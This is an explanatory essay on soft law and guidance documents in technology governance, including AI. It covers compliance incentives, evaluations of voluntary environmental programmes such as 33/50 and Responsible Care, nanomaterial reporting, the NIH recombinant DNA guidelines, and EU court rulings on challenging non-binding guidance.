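# Soft law and guidance documents: how well they steer fast-moving technologies

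## What is soft law, and why would anyone follow it?

Soft law sets expectations for conduct that courts and regulators cannot directly enforce. It includes guidelines, codes of practice, technical standards, statements of principle and public promises by companies. Hard law consists of binding rules, such as statutes and regulations, that carry legal penalties when broken. Governments rely on soft law in data protection, bank supervision, internet governance and artificial intelligence (AI), and most of all where a technology changes faster than a legislature can write statutes.

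In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but "are not directly enforceable by government". The word "directly" matters because most of the reasons firms have for complying are indirect.

Some lawyers reject the category. The French jurist Prosper Weil held in 1983 that such obligations are "simply not law at all". Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, quote Weil and disagree. They see a spectrum from fully binding treaties to purely political positions, with soft law fading out as commitments weaken. Their definition covers both non-binding texts that interpret a binding rule and promises that create expectations about future conduct. These differ because a firm that ignores a regulator's reading of a statute may well be breaking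 the statute, while one that ignores its own promise may not be breaking any law. The binding rule behind a soft instrument is usually called legal backing, and how much it affects firms' behavior is an empirical question.

### A difference of degree

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, worked out a way to place rules between the soft and hard poles. The five scholars, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal among them, rate a rule on three dimensions:

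- **Obligation:** how far the rule legally binds those it addresses.
- **Precision:** how clearly it specifies the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation:** how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

Each dimension varies by degree and independently of the others. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives almost nobody authority to rule on a breach. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation, is moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. Some binding texts require very little. The International Monetary Fund's articles, for example, oblige members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

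Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the definition, because if a rule counted as hard only when people obeyed it, nobody could test whether harder rules get more obedience. They also warn against equating precision with constraint. If drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour take "drive slowly" to mean 40, that vague instruction will slow them more than a 55-mile-per-hour limit. Usually, though, vagueness helps the parties a rule governs, because they interpret it themselves when no court or agency is available to do so.

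The scheme was designed for states. Unlike states, companies work inside a national legal system that already has courts and regulators, so a non-binding text can exist alongside an enforced statute. Four common instruments show how much difference this makes.

A guidance document is a regulator's non-binding statement of how it interprets a binding rule or what practice it expects. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a clear affirmative act for valid consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, interprets this requirement in its guidelines to mean that scrolling down a web page is not enough.

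"Comply or explain" is a duty to either follow a non-binding rule or state publicly why not. For example, under the UK Corporate Governance Code, one person should not be both chair and chief executive. A listed company may still combine the posts, but the listing rules require it to explain why.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards, including many of the internet's protocols. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) disclaims any attempt to mandate or police the use of these standards. An IETF standard specifies only what a product must do if its maker claims to follow it.

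A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a firm has no legal duty to make, usually with no stated penalty for breaking it. The seven AI principles Google announced in June 2018 are an example.

Abbott and colleagues themselves rate technical standards as low on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation, and they put guidelines near the bottom of the obligation scale. Their criteria, applied to all four instruments, give roughly this:

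| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB guidelines on consent | Low for the guidelines, high for the GDPR behind them | Fairly high | High: authorities and courts apply the GDPR |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Low for the content, high for the duty to explain | Medium | Low: shareholders mostly judge the explanation |
| IETF protocol standard | Low | High | Low |
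| Google's AI principles | Low | Low | Low: Google interprets its own promise |

### Why governments use it anyway

The standard argument for soft law starts from what Marchant calls the pacing problem: technology develops faster than legislatures and agencies can make rules for it. A UK House of Lords committee heard in 2018 that detailed legislation "can almost be out of date by time it is enacted". AI is also hard to regulate because it cuts across industries and agencies' remits, and no existing regulator is responsible for some of its risks, such as job losses.

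Marchant's favourite example is nanotechnology. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law could govern the field. The United States still had no nanotechnology statute when he wrote. Liu's *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) gives a more recent example. The AI Civil Rights Act, which would require risk reviews before deployment, was introduced in Congress in 2024 and again in December 2025, but had not reached a floor vote by September 2026. Meanwhile, in June 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 to ask developers of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) to voluntarily submit unreleased models for federal assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners get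 them. The order forbids mandatory licensing.

Guidance documents have the same advantage on a smaller scale. A US agency must publish a draft, take public comments, and complete other onerous steps to issue a full regulation, but it can issue guidance far more easily (Parrillo 2019, *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*).

The pacing problem is hard to confirm from outside, because a legislature that cannot keep up looks the same as one that does not want to act. The nanotechnology story fits either reading. In January 2019 Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless a disaster forced it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 without such a disaster. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), traces the act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines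 that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. Lawyers call it hardening when a soft rule becomes binding or a legislature ties it to a binding one. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), soft law dominated AI governance at first and now shares the field with hard law. The pacing problem therefore seems a good explanation of why soft law comes first, but a weaker reason not to follow it with binding law.

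Soft law has advantages besides speed. Drafters can revise it as they learn, try several versions at once, and take up any concern a technology raises, including those no agency has statutory authority to address. It can also apply across borders. Marchant and Brad Allenby argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2017) that formal treaties take too many resources to work for most technologies, which leaves standards, codes of conduct and international forums.

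This flexibility also makes opportunism easier. Guzman and Meyer analyze this tradeoff for agreements between states, but their logic is general. Parties break an agreement's rules either to exploit partners who keep cooperating or to force a change in a rule that has turned out badly. A soft agreement lowers the penalty in both cases, so it is the better choice only when the expected gain from shedding bad rules exceeds the expected loss from opportunism. That condition is plausible for a young technology, where today's rule may look foolish in two years. It becomes less plausible as the rule proves sound and ignoring it becomes more profitable.

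Marchant favours soft law but lists several faults. The wording is often too general for anyone to measure compliance. Participation is incomplete, because the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" stay out and can still benefit from the trust the others earn. Some programmes are whitewash and make a neglected problem look as if someone were dealing with it. Soft law also reassures the public less than a regulator would. It can therefore give some audiences too much reassurance and others too little. Liu cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively, but that result does not separate distrust of soft law from distrust of Washington.

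Marchant argues that some vagueness in soft law is unavoidable, because the uncertainty that keeps legislators from writing a statute also keeps drafters from writing precise principles. IETF protocols are a partial counterexample, since they are soft law but extremely precise. The engineers who write them mostly share the goal of making their products connect. AI principles have to suit signatories who want different things, which probably explains more of the vagueness than the pace of the technology does.

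### What 634 programmes contained

Marchant, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, also at Arizona State, and their team found 634 soft law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 90% of these appeared from 2017 to 2019. The public sector alone created 36%, so soft law is not just industry regulating itself.

Most of the 634 soft law instruments were statements of intent. The OECD's *Soft law 2.0* lists 344 recommendations and strategies and 158 sets of principles, together 79% of the total. It also lists 60 standards, 23 professional guidelines or codes of conduct, and 16 certification or voluntary programmes. The rest were partnerships and moratoria. About 82% of all the instruments aimed to influence people outside the organisation that wrote them.

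Marchant reports in the Carnegie Council article that about two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism to ensure they would be carried out as promised. This is consistent with the Brookings piece, in which about 30% publicly mentioned some means of enforcement or implementation. Even 30% is generous, because the researchers counted staff training, internal procedures and a dedicated budget as well as third-party verification, so a programme could qualify without any outside check. On the other hand, some organisations may have had a mechanism that they didn't make public. The count covers only the contents of documents up to 2019, so it cannot show whether anyone followed them.

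### Reasons to comply

The most obvious reason to follow soft law is fear of the binding rule behind it. Under an EDPB guideline, for example, scrolling through a website does not count as consent. No court will fine a website owner for departing from the guideline itself, but the owner knows from it how the authorities that agreed it will see the case. Those authorities also enforce the GDPR, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Judges may eventually read the GDPR differently, but few firms want to pay for that lawsuit. Even a voluntary commitment can have legal backing. Marchant points out that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that publicly commits to a code and then doesn't follow it.

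Where no statute exists yet, the threat of one may give firms some reason to follow soft law. Marchant and Gutierrez, in the OECD piece, use the example of video game publishers, who built their age-rating system to keep government out of their sector. The threat has to be credible, however. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights as a voluntary framework and promised to work with Congress to make it law. Liu recounts that a draft bill in 2015 drew heavy criticism from industry and advocacy groups and never found a sponsor. Firms can also free-ride. If good conduct staves off a statute, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing, so a single firm among hundreds has little reason to take on the burden.

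Firms that depend on a supervisor face a more personal form of pressure. A bank or a drug company deals with the same officials year after year and needs their approval for its next move, so quarrelling over a non-binding document is rarely worth the ill will. Parrillo interviewed 135 people across eight regulatory areas, including agency officials, industry lawyers and NGO staff. In a summary of the study for the Yale Journal on Regulation, he finds that when people complain that guidance binds firms in practice, the complaint often has a factual basis.

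Liu describes a similar dependence inside government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. In 2016 officials rebuilt the annual audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions. In 2017 the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and a poor report put their technology budgets at risk. This made the framework hardly voluntary for agencies, though it remains voluntary for private infrastructure companies. Liu says it spread to the private sector through government contracts. That is plausible, but the essay gives no adoption figures to support it.

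Some firms follow guidance because they want certainty about what is allowed. In *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance*, a review of Parrillo's study, Rubin (2022) identifies clarity as what firms want most. "Tell [me] what I can do and what I can't do," one interviewee asked, promising to devise a business model within those limits. A firm can want this certainty even when it dislikes the answer. Several US states now offer some certainty to organisations that comply with recognised standards. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah give organisations a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes align with standards such as NIST's. Fryc notes in *Incentives or Obligations* that Texas gives developers and deployers of AI a defence if they comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or something equivalent.

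Reputation appears on every list of reasons to follow soft law, and there is one good measurement of its effect. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied firms penalised by the United Kingdom's financial regulators. Each penalty is announced once, with full details, so the share price reaction is easier to isolate than elsewhere. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it followed only misconduct that harmed customers or investors. An earlier version of the study, from 2011, reported that fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices. Reputation therefore protects the people a firm trades with much more than it protects bystanders, who suffer many of the harms that codes on AI or online content address. The study also measured reactions only to official penalties,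 which follow an investigation, and a broken promise that no authority has looked into may well cost a firm far less.

Compatibility is the least problematic motive for following soft law. If a company makes network equipment that ignores the common protocol, the equipment won't work with anyone else's. Guzman and Meyer call this a coordination problem. Once everyone knows which rule the others will use, following it is in each party's interest, so no penalty is necessary. Most contested questions in technology policy are not coordination problems. Marchant concedes in the Carnegie Council article that companies are harder to persuade when guidelines, such as those against manipulating users, hurt their profits.

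Contracts and liability also give firms a reason to follow soft law. An organisation that has something a firm needs can make compliance a condition of providing it. Leading journals require stem cell researchers to show that they meet agreed standards before publication, and some insurers required nanotechnology firms to have risk management programmes before covering them. Business partners and grant agencies can do the same.

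The effect of voluntary standards on liability is more contested. Someone injured by a product may cite a voluntary standard to show that the maker was careless. Fryc calls NIST's framework and a comparable international standard, ISO 42001, emerging "de facto legal requirements", but the best available evidence supports a weaker claim. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported US decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms. It found that courts treated standards as evidence to weigh with everything else. Meeting a standard almost never settled a case, and failing to meet one was rarely enough to lose it. Reform proposals also suggest that courts do not already give full protection to makers who meet standards. Marchant (2025) argues that conformity with safety standards for autonomous vehicles should give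 makers a partial shield in court, and *Private Standards as Liability Shields* sets out a plan for states to create such a shield for AI by law.

### The firm's calculation

These motives fit into a simple inequality. A firm complies when

C < (p × F) + R + M

Here C is what compliance costs the firm, including profit it gives up. The chance of a penalty for ignoring the instrument is p, and F is the size of that penalty, whether a fine, damages or trouble with a supervisor. R is the reputational gain. M is the market gain, which includes compatibility with other companies' products, contracts, cheaper insurance and less time with lawyers. The threat of legislation also counts toward p and F, but only to the extent that this firm's own refusal makes a statute more likely. That effect may be considerable in an industry of five large companies, but it is close to zero in an industry of five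 thousand.

The terms also depend on what other firms do. M grows with each firm that adopts a network protocol, while C grows with each competitor that ignores a costly restraint and takes customers from the firms that follow it.

Suppose a regulator recommends that companies delete customers' browsing records after twelve months. The numbers in this example are invented. Firm A already deletes them after fourteen months, and complying would cost it €1 million a year. Firm B keeps them for three years and would lose €4 million. Firm C sells advertising based on a decade of records and would lose €9 million. By complying, each firm would gain €1 million in reputation and another €1 million in the market.

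In the case with legal backing, the recommendation interprets a privacy statute. A firm that ignores it faces a 10% chance each year of an €80 million fine, an expected annual loss of €8 million. The right-hand side is then €10 million, so all three firms comply.

Without the statute, p × F is zero and the right-hand side drops to €2 million. Firm A complies. B and C do not.

A rarely enforced statute gives much the same result. If the chance of a fine is 2% instead of 10%, the right-hand side falls to €3.6 million and only A complies. B complies once the chance passes 2.5%, and C once it passes 8.75%. Soft law with an active regulator behind it can therefore achieve more compliance than a binding rule with an idle one.

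The example also shows who will stay out of a voluntary code. C's cost is high because its conduct is furthest from the code's terms, so the firm whose change would matter most has the strongest reason not to sign. A signs, complies fully, and shortens its storage period by two months. Anyone who looked only at signatories would report full compliance. Researchers therefore need separate measures of participation (who signed), adherence (who follows the code) and effect (who behaves differently because of it).

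In the example so far, every firm that signs also complies. But signing alone takes almost no effort, and a firm gets some of the reputational benefit as soon as it announces that it has signed. If the code requires only "responsible" storage of data, C can sign and improve its reputation without changing how it stores data. The prediction that high-cost firms won't sign is therefore most reliable when the code is precise enough for outsiders to see a breach.

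Enforcing promises changes C's choice again. Suppose the FTC or its equivalent has a 5% chance of catching C in a broken promise and would fine it €60 million. The expected loss of €3 million is more than the €2 million C could hope to gain by signing and doing nothing, and C can avoid that loss by never promising anything. Stricter enforcement of voluntary commitments would make the signatories more honest, but fewer companies would probably sign while signing is optional.

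## How is compliance measured, and what did earlier voluntary programmes achieve?

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Participation in this 33/50 Program reached 1,294 companies, which were 13% of those eligible but accounted for more than 60% of the pollution (EPA, 1999). Adherence was 76%, as 593 of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure against 1988 met or beat them. The programme's effect is the difference between what these companies released and what they would have released without the programme. Nobody can observe the second quantity, and economists have disagreed about it ever since.

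A firm can comply fully with a voluntary code without changing anything, most simply by promising what it has already done. Because the 33/50 programme measured reductions from 1988, a company that had cleaned up in 1989 had already fulfilled part of its pledge when it joined. According to *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, about 40% of the reductions claimed by 1992 predated the programme, and 26% were made by companies that never joined.

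Firms also choose whether to join. One that has already ordered cleaner equipment for its own reasons loses nothing by pledging to pollute less, and its later improvement then looks like an effect of the programme. Researchers call this selection bias, and it can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that firms that find pollution hard to cut may join to learn from the others. Their slow progress then counts against the programme.

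Vague terms are easy to comply with. Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's code, requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but sets no level. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the best-known study of the code, that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

### Ways to estimate the effect

The crudest method compares signers before and after they sign. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) does this, reporting a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. New laws, a recession, a shift in what customers buy or a change in bookkeeping could produce the same fall. Most of the American studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which facilities must report their own releases. In 1989 EPA let facilities report ammonium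 sulfate as ammonia, which, according to GAO, cut reported pollution by about 400 million pounds without cutting actual pollution. Ammonium sulfate was not among the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 programme, but companies could also change how they estimated their releases of those 17, and nobody checked the results.

Comparing signers with non-signers in the same year removes whatever affects everyone equally. It leaves selection bias untouched. Most of the better studies therefore combine the two comparisons, in a method called difference-in-differences:

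effect = (change among signers) − (change among non-signers)

If signers cut emissions by 30 tonnes and non-signers by 20, the programme's estimated effect is a cut of 10 tonnes. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme, which is doubtful if the signers were already improving faster. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by matching each signer with a non-signer that looked equally likely to join, based on traits such as size and industry. Matching can't account for traits missing from the data, such as a manager's plans.

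Comparing signers with non-signers can also mislead, because a programme may change the non-signers too. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) found signs of this in Ohio. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest emitters to join a programme called Tox-Minus, in which each facility set its own goal. Forty-four accepted, and nine uninvited facilities also joined. Invited facilities cut their air emissions significantly whether they joined or not. Managers may have taken the invitation as a sign that the regulator was watching. Some of the fall may also reflect how Ohio chose the facilities, since those picked for high emissions in one year often emit less later. Either way, a study that compared only the facilities that accepted with those that refused would have missed most of the reduction.

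When firms join a programme in different years, researchers can compare each firm with its own past and with firms that have not joined yet, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between them. But the estimate depends entirely on firms that join during the study period, and there may be few of them. A firm may also join in the same year its new equipment arrives, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

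Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use an instrumental variable, which is something that makes joining more likely but does not otherwise affect the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join Responsible Care. Dow's Louisiana plant would then become a participant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

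### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member had to adopt the programme's code of more than 100 management practices, but companies graded their own progress. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

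King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Participants were dirtier than their peers at the start. This fits a vague code that any firm can sign to improve its reputation. With a demanding code, one would expect the opposite, because high costs would keep the worst performers out.

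In the simpler models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's lasting traits. This is only weak evidence that membership had no effect, because the result depends on firms that joined or left after 1990, and membership only grew from 130 to 160.

King and Lenox also compared firms' improvement before and after the code existed. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 12 percentage points among non-members but only about 1 point among members. They suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care had an effect, but on firms that hadn't joined. Another possible explanation is that members reported more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start and could distort the later comparison.

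Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a similar conclusion using a longer run of data and the Dow-style instruments. Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size, measured by number of employees. In some versions of the model, joining raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9%. The average plant was cutting this pollution by 6% a year, so the increase would cancel a year's progress or slightly more. Because the increase appears in only some versions, the failure to find a reduction is the more robust result.

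Critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required members to hire independent auditors. This change is about the closest the industry has come to testing whether stricter enforcement would help. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents, although serious accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

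The auditors' criteria probably explain much of this. Auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and tracking environmental goals, but those goals can be unambitious. Outside auditing can therefore raise adherence without reducing emissions. But ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also relies on outside auditors, and *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) cites two studies in which companies that adopted it polluted less.

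King and Lenox contrast the chemical association with the nuclear industry, whose operators set up their own safety institute. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such regulatory power to call on. That power may not fully explain the nuclear scheme's better reputation, because reactor operators are also few and face little competition.

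### The argument over 33/50

The 33/50 Program had a numerical target, a deadline and a list of chemicals, so vagueness is less of a problem. Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, and other companies cut theirs by 40%. The evidence for the programme's success is weaker when the years before EPA sent the first invitations, in March 1991, are separated out. The table gives average yearly rates of decline, calculated from the totals in EPA's final record.

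| Releases and transfers | 1988–1990 | 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted chemicals, participating companies | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Targeted chemicals, other companies | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| Targeted chemicals, all companies | 8.0% | 11.9% |
| Other chemicals in the inventory | 7.4% | 5.7% |

Before being asked to join, participants were already ahead of non-participants by about 7 percentage points a year, and during the programme they were ahead by 6. Both groups sped up, but the gap between them did not widen, so on this evidence joining added nothing.

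The bottom two rows look much better for EPA. Before 1991 the targeted chemicals were declining at almost the same pace as the rest of the inventory, and afterwards they declined twice as fast, so something was reducing those 17 chemicals in particular. EPA officials thought the programme had also influenced companies outside it, as seems to have happened later in Ohio. But the Montreal Protocol was forcing industry to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, some of which were on the list, and Congress had just told EPA to write binding standards for 189 toxic air pollutants. EPA's figures show that the targeted chemicals that don't harm the ozone layer still fell by 50% from 1988 to 1995, so the Montreal Protocol can't explain the whole decline, though the coming air standards might explain much of the rest.

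Economists who used the detailed data have disagreed in a similar way. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that the programme had led to significant reductions. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, report the objection that this effect disappears once the model accounts for changes over time that affected all firms.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, tried to exclude the effect of the publicity that companies earned by joining. They took 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had all joined, and compared those that had made their own commitment to EPA with those that had not. The commitment made no difference. This method holds the parent company's attitude constant, but if head office responded to the programme by ordering cuts at every site, both groups would improve and the comparison would show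 no effect.

Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also classified facilities by whether each facility itself took part, but found the opposite: participants' releases fell significantly faster. The effect was smaller when they counted participation by firm. Vidovic and Khanna had objected to an earlier version of the study because its comparison group mixed uncommitted sites of participating companies with sites of companies that never joined.

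Hoang and colleagues, who studied about 20,000 facilities, give the most favourable estimate. They calculate that participation cut pollution from the programme's chemicals by up to 66% while it ran, and by another 20 to 30% between 1996 and 2013. They also found that participants cut chemicals outside the programme, by as much as 27% while it ran and up to 60% later, which they interpret as a spillover from new habits and technology. Selection bias would produce the same pattern. If the companies that joined were going to clean up anyway, they would have cut their pollution for years, including from chemicals that weren't on EPA's list.

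Most likely, the campaign as a whole and the forthcoming law together reduced releases of the targeted chemicals, and signing the pledge made little difference. This is a judgement about conflicting studies, and Bi and Khanna's result is serious evidence against it.

Other programmes have done no better on average. Griffiths and colleagues' review of the American evidence describes the results for federal programmes as mixed. Members of Climate Wise, an EPA scheme, improved for a year or two, but the gain then disappeared. Participants in a federal greenhouse gas registry increased their emissions while non-participants reduced theirs. State pollution prevention programmes, however, cut the average facility's toxic releases by 10 to 15% compared with states that had none. That estimate comes from comparing whole states, so it may include effects on companies that never joined a programme.

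### Counting nanomaterials

Regulators often want information about a new technology before they restrict it. By the mid-2000s, companies were selling materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, and governments didn't know which materials were being sold, in what amounts, or how toxic they were. Asking companies for this information seemed a modest first step.

Britain's environment department, Defra, ran a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials from September 2006 to September 2008 and received about a dozen submissions. EPA ran its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program from January 2008 to the end of 2009. After a year, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to the more demanding task of producing new test data. EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported.

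Since January 2013, France has required anyone who produces, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to declare it or risk a fine. The first round brought in about 3,400 declarations and the second more than 10,000.

The difference between the totals does not show that compulsion works hundreds of times better. A French declaration covers one substance handled by one company in one year, and distributors file as well as manufacturers, so a material that passes through five firms can generate five declarations. Most of the tonnage consists of old industrial products such as carbon black and silica, which few people worried about nanotechnology had in mind. The French count also came several years later, when the market was larger. The American 90% is more informative than any ratio between the three totals, because it compares what companies reported with an estimate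 of what existed. France's second round also shows that a legal duty takes time to reach everyone it covers, since the market did not come close to tripling in a year.

Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by differences in counting alone. Companies lost nothing by keeping quiet, whereas volunteering meant paying staff to assemble data and might alert competitors or regulators to something awkward. EPA wrote a binding reporting rule for nanomaterials in 2017.

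### Recombinant DNA and the power of the purse

Biologists had a more effective arrangement thirty years earlier, also without a statute. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by risk, prescribed containment for each level and banned a few kinds.

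NIH had no authority to regulate laboratories, but it funded a large share of them and made its recombinant DNA guidelines a condition of its grants. An institution that takes NIH money for this research must make all its recombinant DNA work comply, including projects with private sponsors. It must also have a biosafety committee to review experiments. NIH can suspend or withdraw funds if the institution breaks the rules, so one careless professor puts colleagues' grants at risk, which gives them good reason to monitor one another.

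NIH did use this power. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Italy and Israel with recombinant genes, without the approvals his university required. He lost research grants as a result, but NIH learned of the breach only after the patients had received the treatment.

The main reason to think behaviour changed is the strength of that incentive. Nearly every American university doing this research had NIH money, so there is no obvious comparison group like the one for Responsible Care. Many scientists also supported the precautions regardless of the incentive.

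NIH could not enforce its guidelines against a biotechnology company that had no NIH grant to lose. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to extend the guidelines to private laboratories but passed none of them. NIH then let companies voluntarily register their biosafety committees and submit projects, with protection for trade secrets. Some did, partly to reassure neighbours and investors. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding in 1977 on everyone who did recombinant DNA research within its limits, including companies. Privately funded laboratories in towns without such an ordinance could still decline to follow the guidelines without penalty from NIH.

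## Can guidance bind in practice, and who can challenge it in court?

NIH could make laboratories follow its guidelines because it paid for their research. Most regulators that issue guidance don't fund the organizations they regulate and rely instead on the statute behind the guidance. The guidance itself has no legal force, which makes it hard to challenge in court. Courts usually review only acts that change someone's legal position, and a non-binding document formally doesn't. A company that believes its regulator has misread the law can therefore end up following the document without being able to challenge it.

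### Why companies obey

Parrillo's 135 interviews are still the best evidence of how guidance becomes binding in practice. The pressure to follow it was strongest on companies that need permission in advance. A drug maker waiting for approval or a factory waiting for an air permit loses money every month the agency takes, and a court victory three years later would be worth little. Companies under continuous supervision feel the pressure too. They face so many rules that hardly any of them complies with every one, so they need officials who will forgive the occasional lapse.

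Parrillo also found pressure to follow guidance inside companies. Compliance officers, whom firms often hire because regulators expect it, tend to see this as part of their job, and they argue against colleagues who would risk ignoring the guidance. Finally, firms fear enforcement, though how much varies a great deal. A hospital that could lose its Medicare payments will seldom challenge an agency's interpretation in court, while a firm that needs no approval, rarely sees an inspector and faces a modest fine can take that risk.

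In the inequality given earlier, guidance raises p, the chance of a penalty, because the regulator has already announced how it will see the case. It may also raise F, since a company that read the guidance and ignored it can't easily claim it made an honest mistake.

Agencies usually reply that guidance is flexible and that anyone may propose another way to comply. Parrillo found that officials were often reluctant to approve alternatives, but seldom because they meant to coerce anyone. Each request takes staff time to assess. An exception for one company brings demands from its competitors, and legislators or campaigners may suspect favouritism. Guidance was flexible in practice where an agency had the staff to consider requests and gave written reasons for each departure, so that others in the same position could claim the same treatment. Parrillo calls this "principled flexibility". The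 interviewees were not a random sample, so the study is better evidence of how the pressure works than of how often companies give in to it.

### The European cases

In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that individuals cannot derive rights from a recommendation, a form of soft law, but that national judges must take it into consideration, especially where it supplements binding European law. A Belgian labour tribunal had asked about two European Commission recommendations from the 1960s on occupational diseases. Judges may disagree with a recommendation after considering it, but a company that departs from one can expect the court to consider it in any later lawsuit.

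Belgium cited this influence when it asked the EU courts to annul a 2014 Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers. It called the recommendation a directive in disguise, and argued that national courts would have to consider it and governments would have to try to comply. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in *Belgium v Commission* (2018). It held that the EU treaties give the institutions "a power to exhort and to persuade" that is separate from their power to bind, and that only binding acts can be annulled. Judges look at an act's wording, content and context, so they could still review a binding order labelled "recommendation". But a genuine recommendation does not become open to annulment just because the institution exceeded its powers in adopting it.

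In 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products. National supervisors had to "make every effort to comply" and to give reasons if they did not. The French supervisor announced in September 2017 that it complied and that the guidelines applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation then challenged the guidelines indirectly, by contesting this announcement in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and arguing that the EBA had no power to issue them.

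The Conseil d'État referred the question to the Court of Justice. In *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court held that nobody could seek annulment of the guidelines directly, because supervisors were free to depart from them. It acknowledged, however, that such guidelines may lead supervisors to press banks to change their practices significantly. A national court could still ask the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid, and the Court would then check strictly whether the agency had stayed within its powers. EU law did not require the federation to show that the guidelines directly and individually concerned it before challenging them in a national court.

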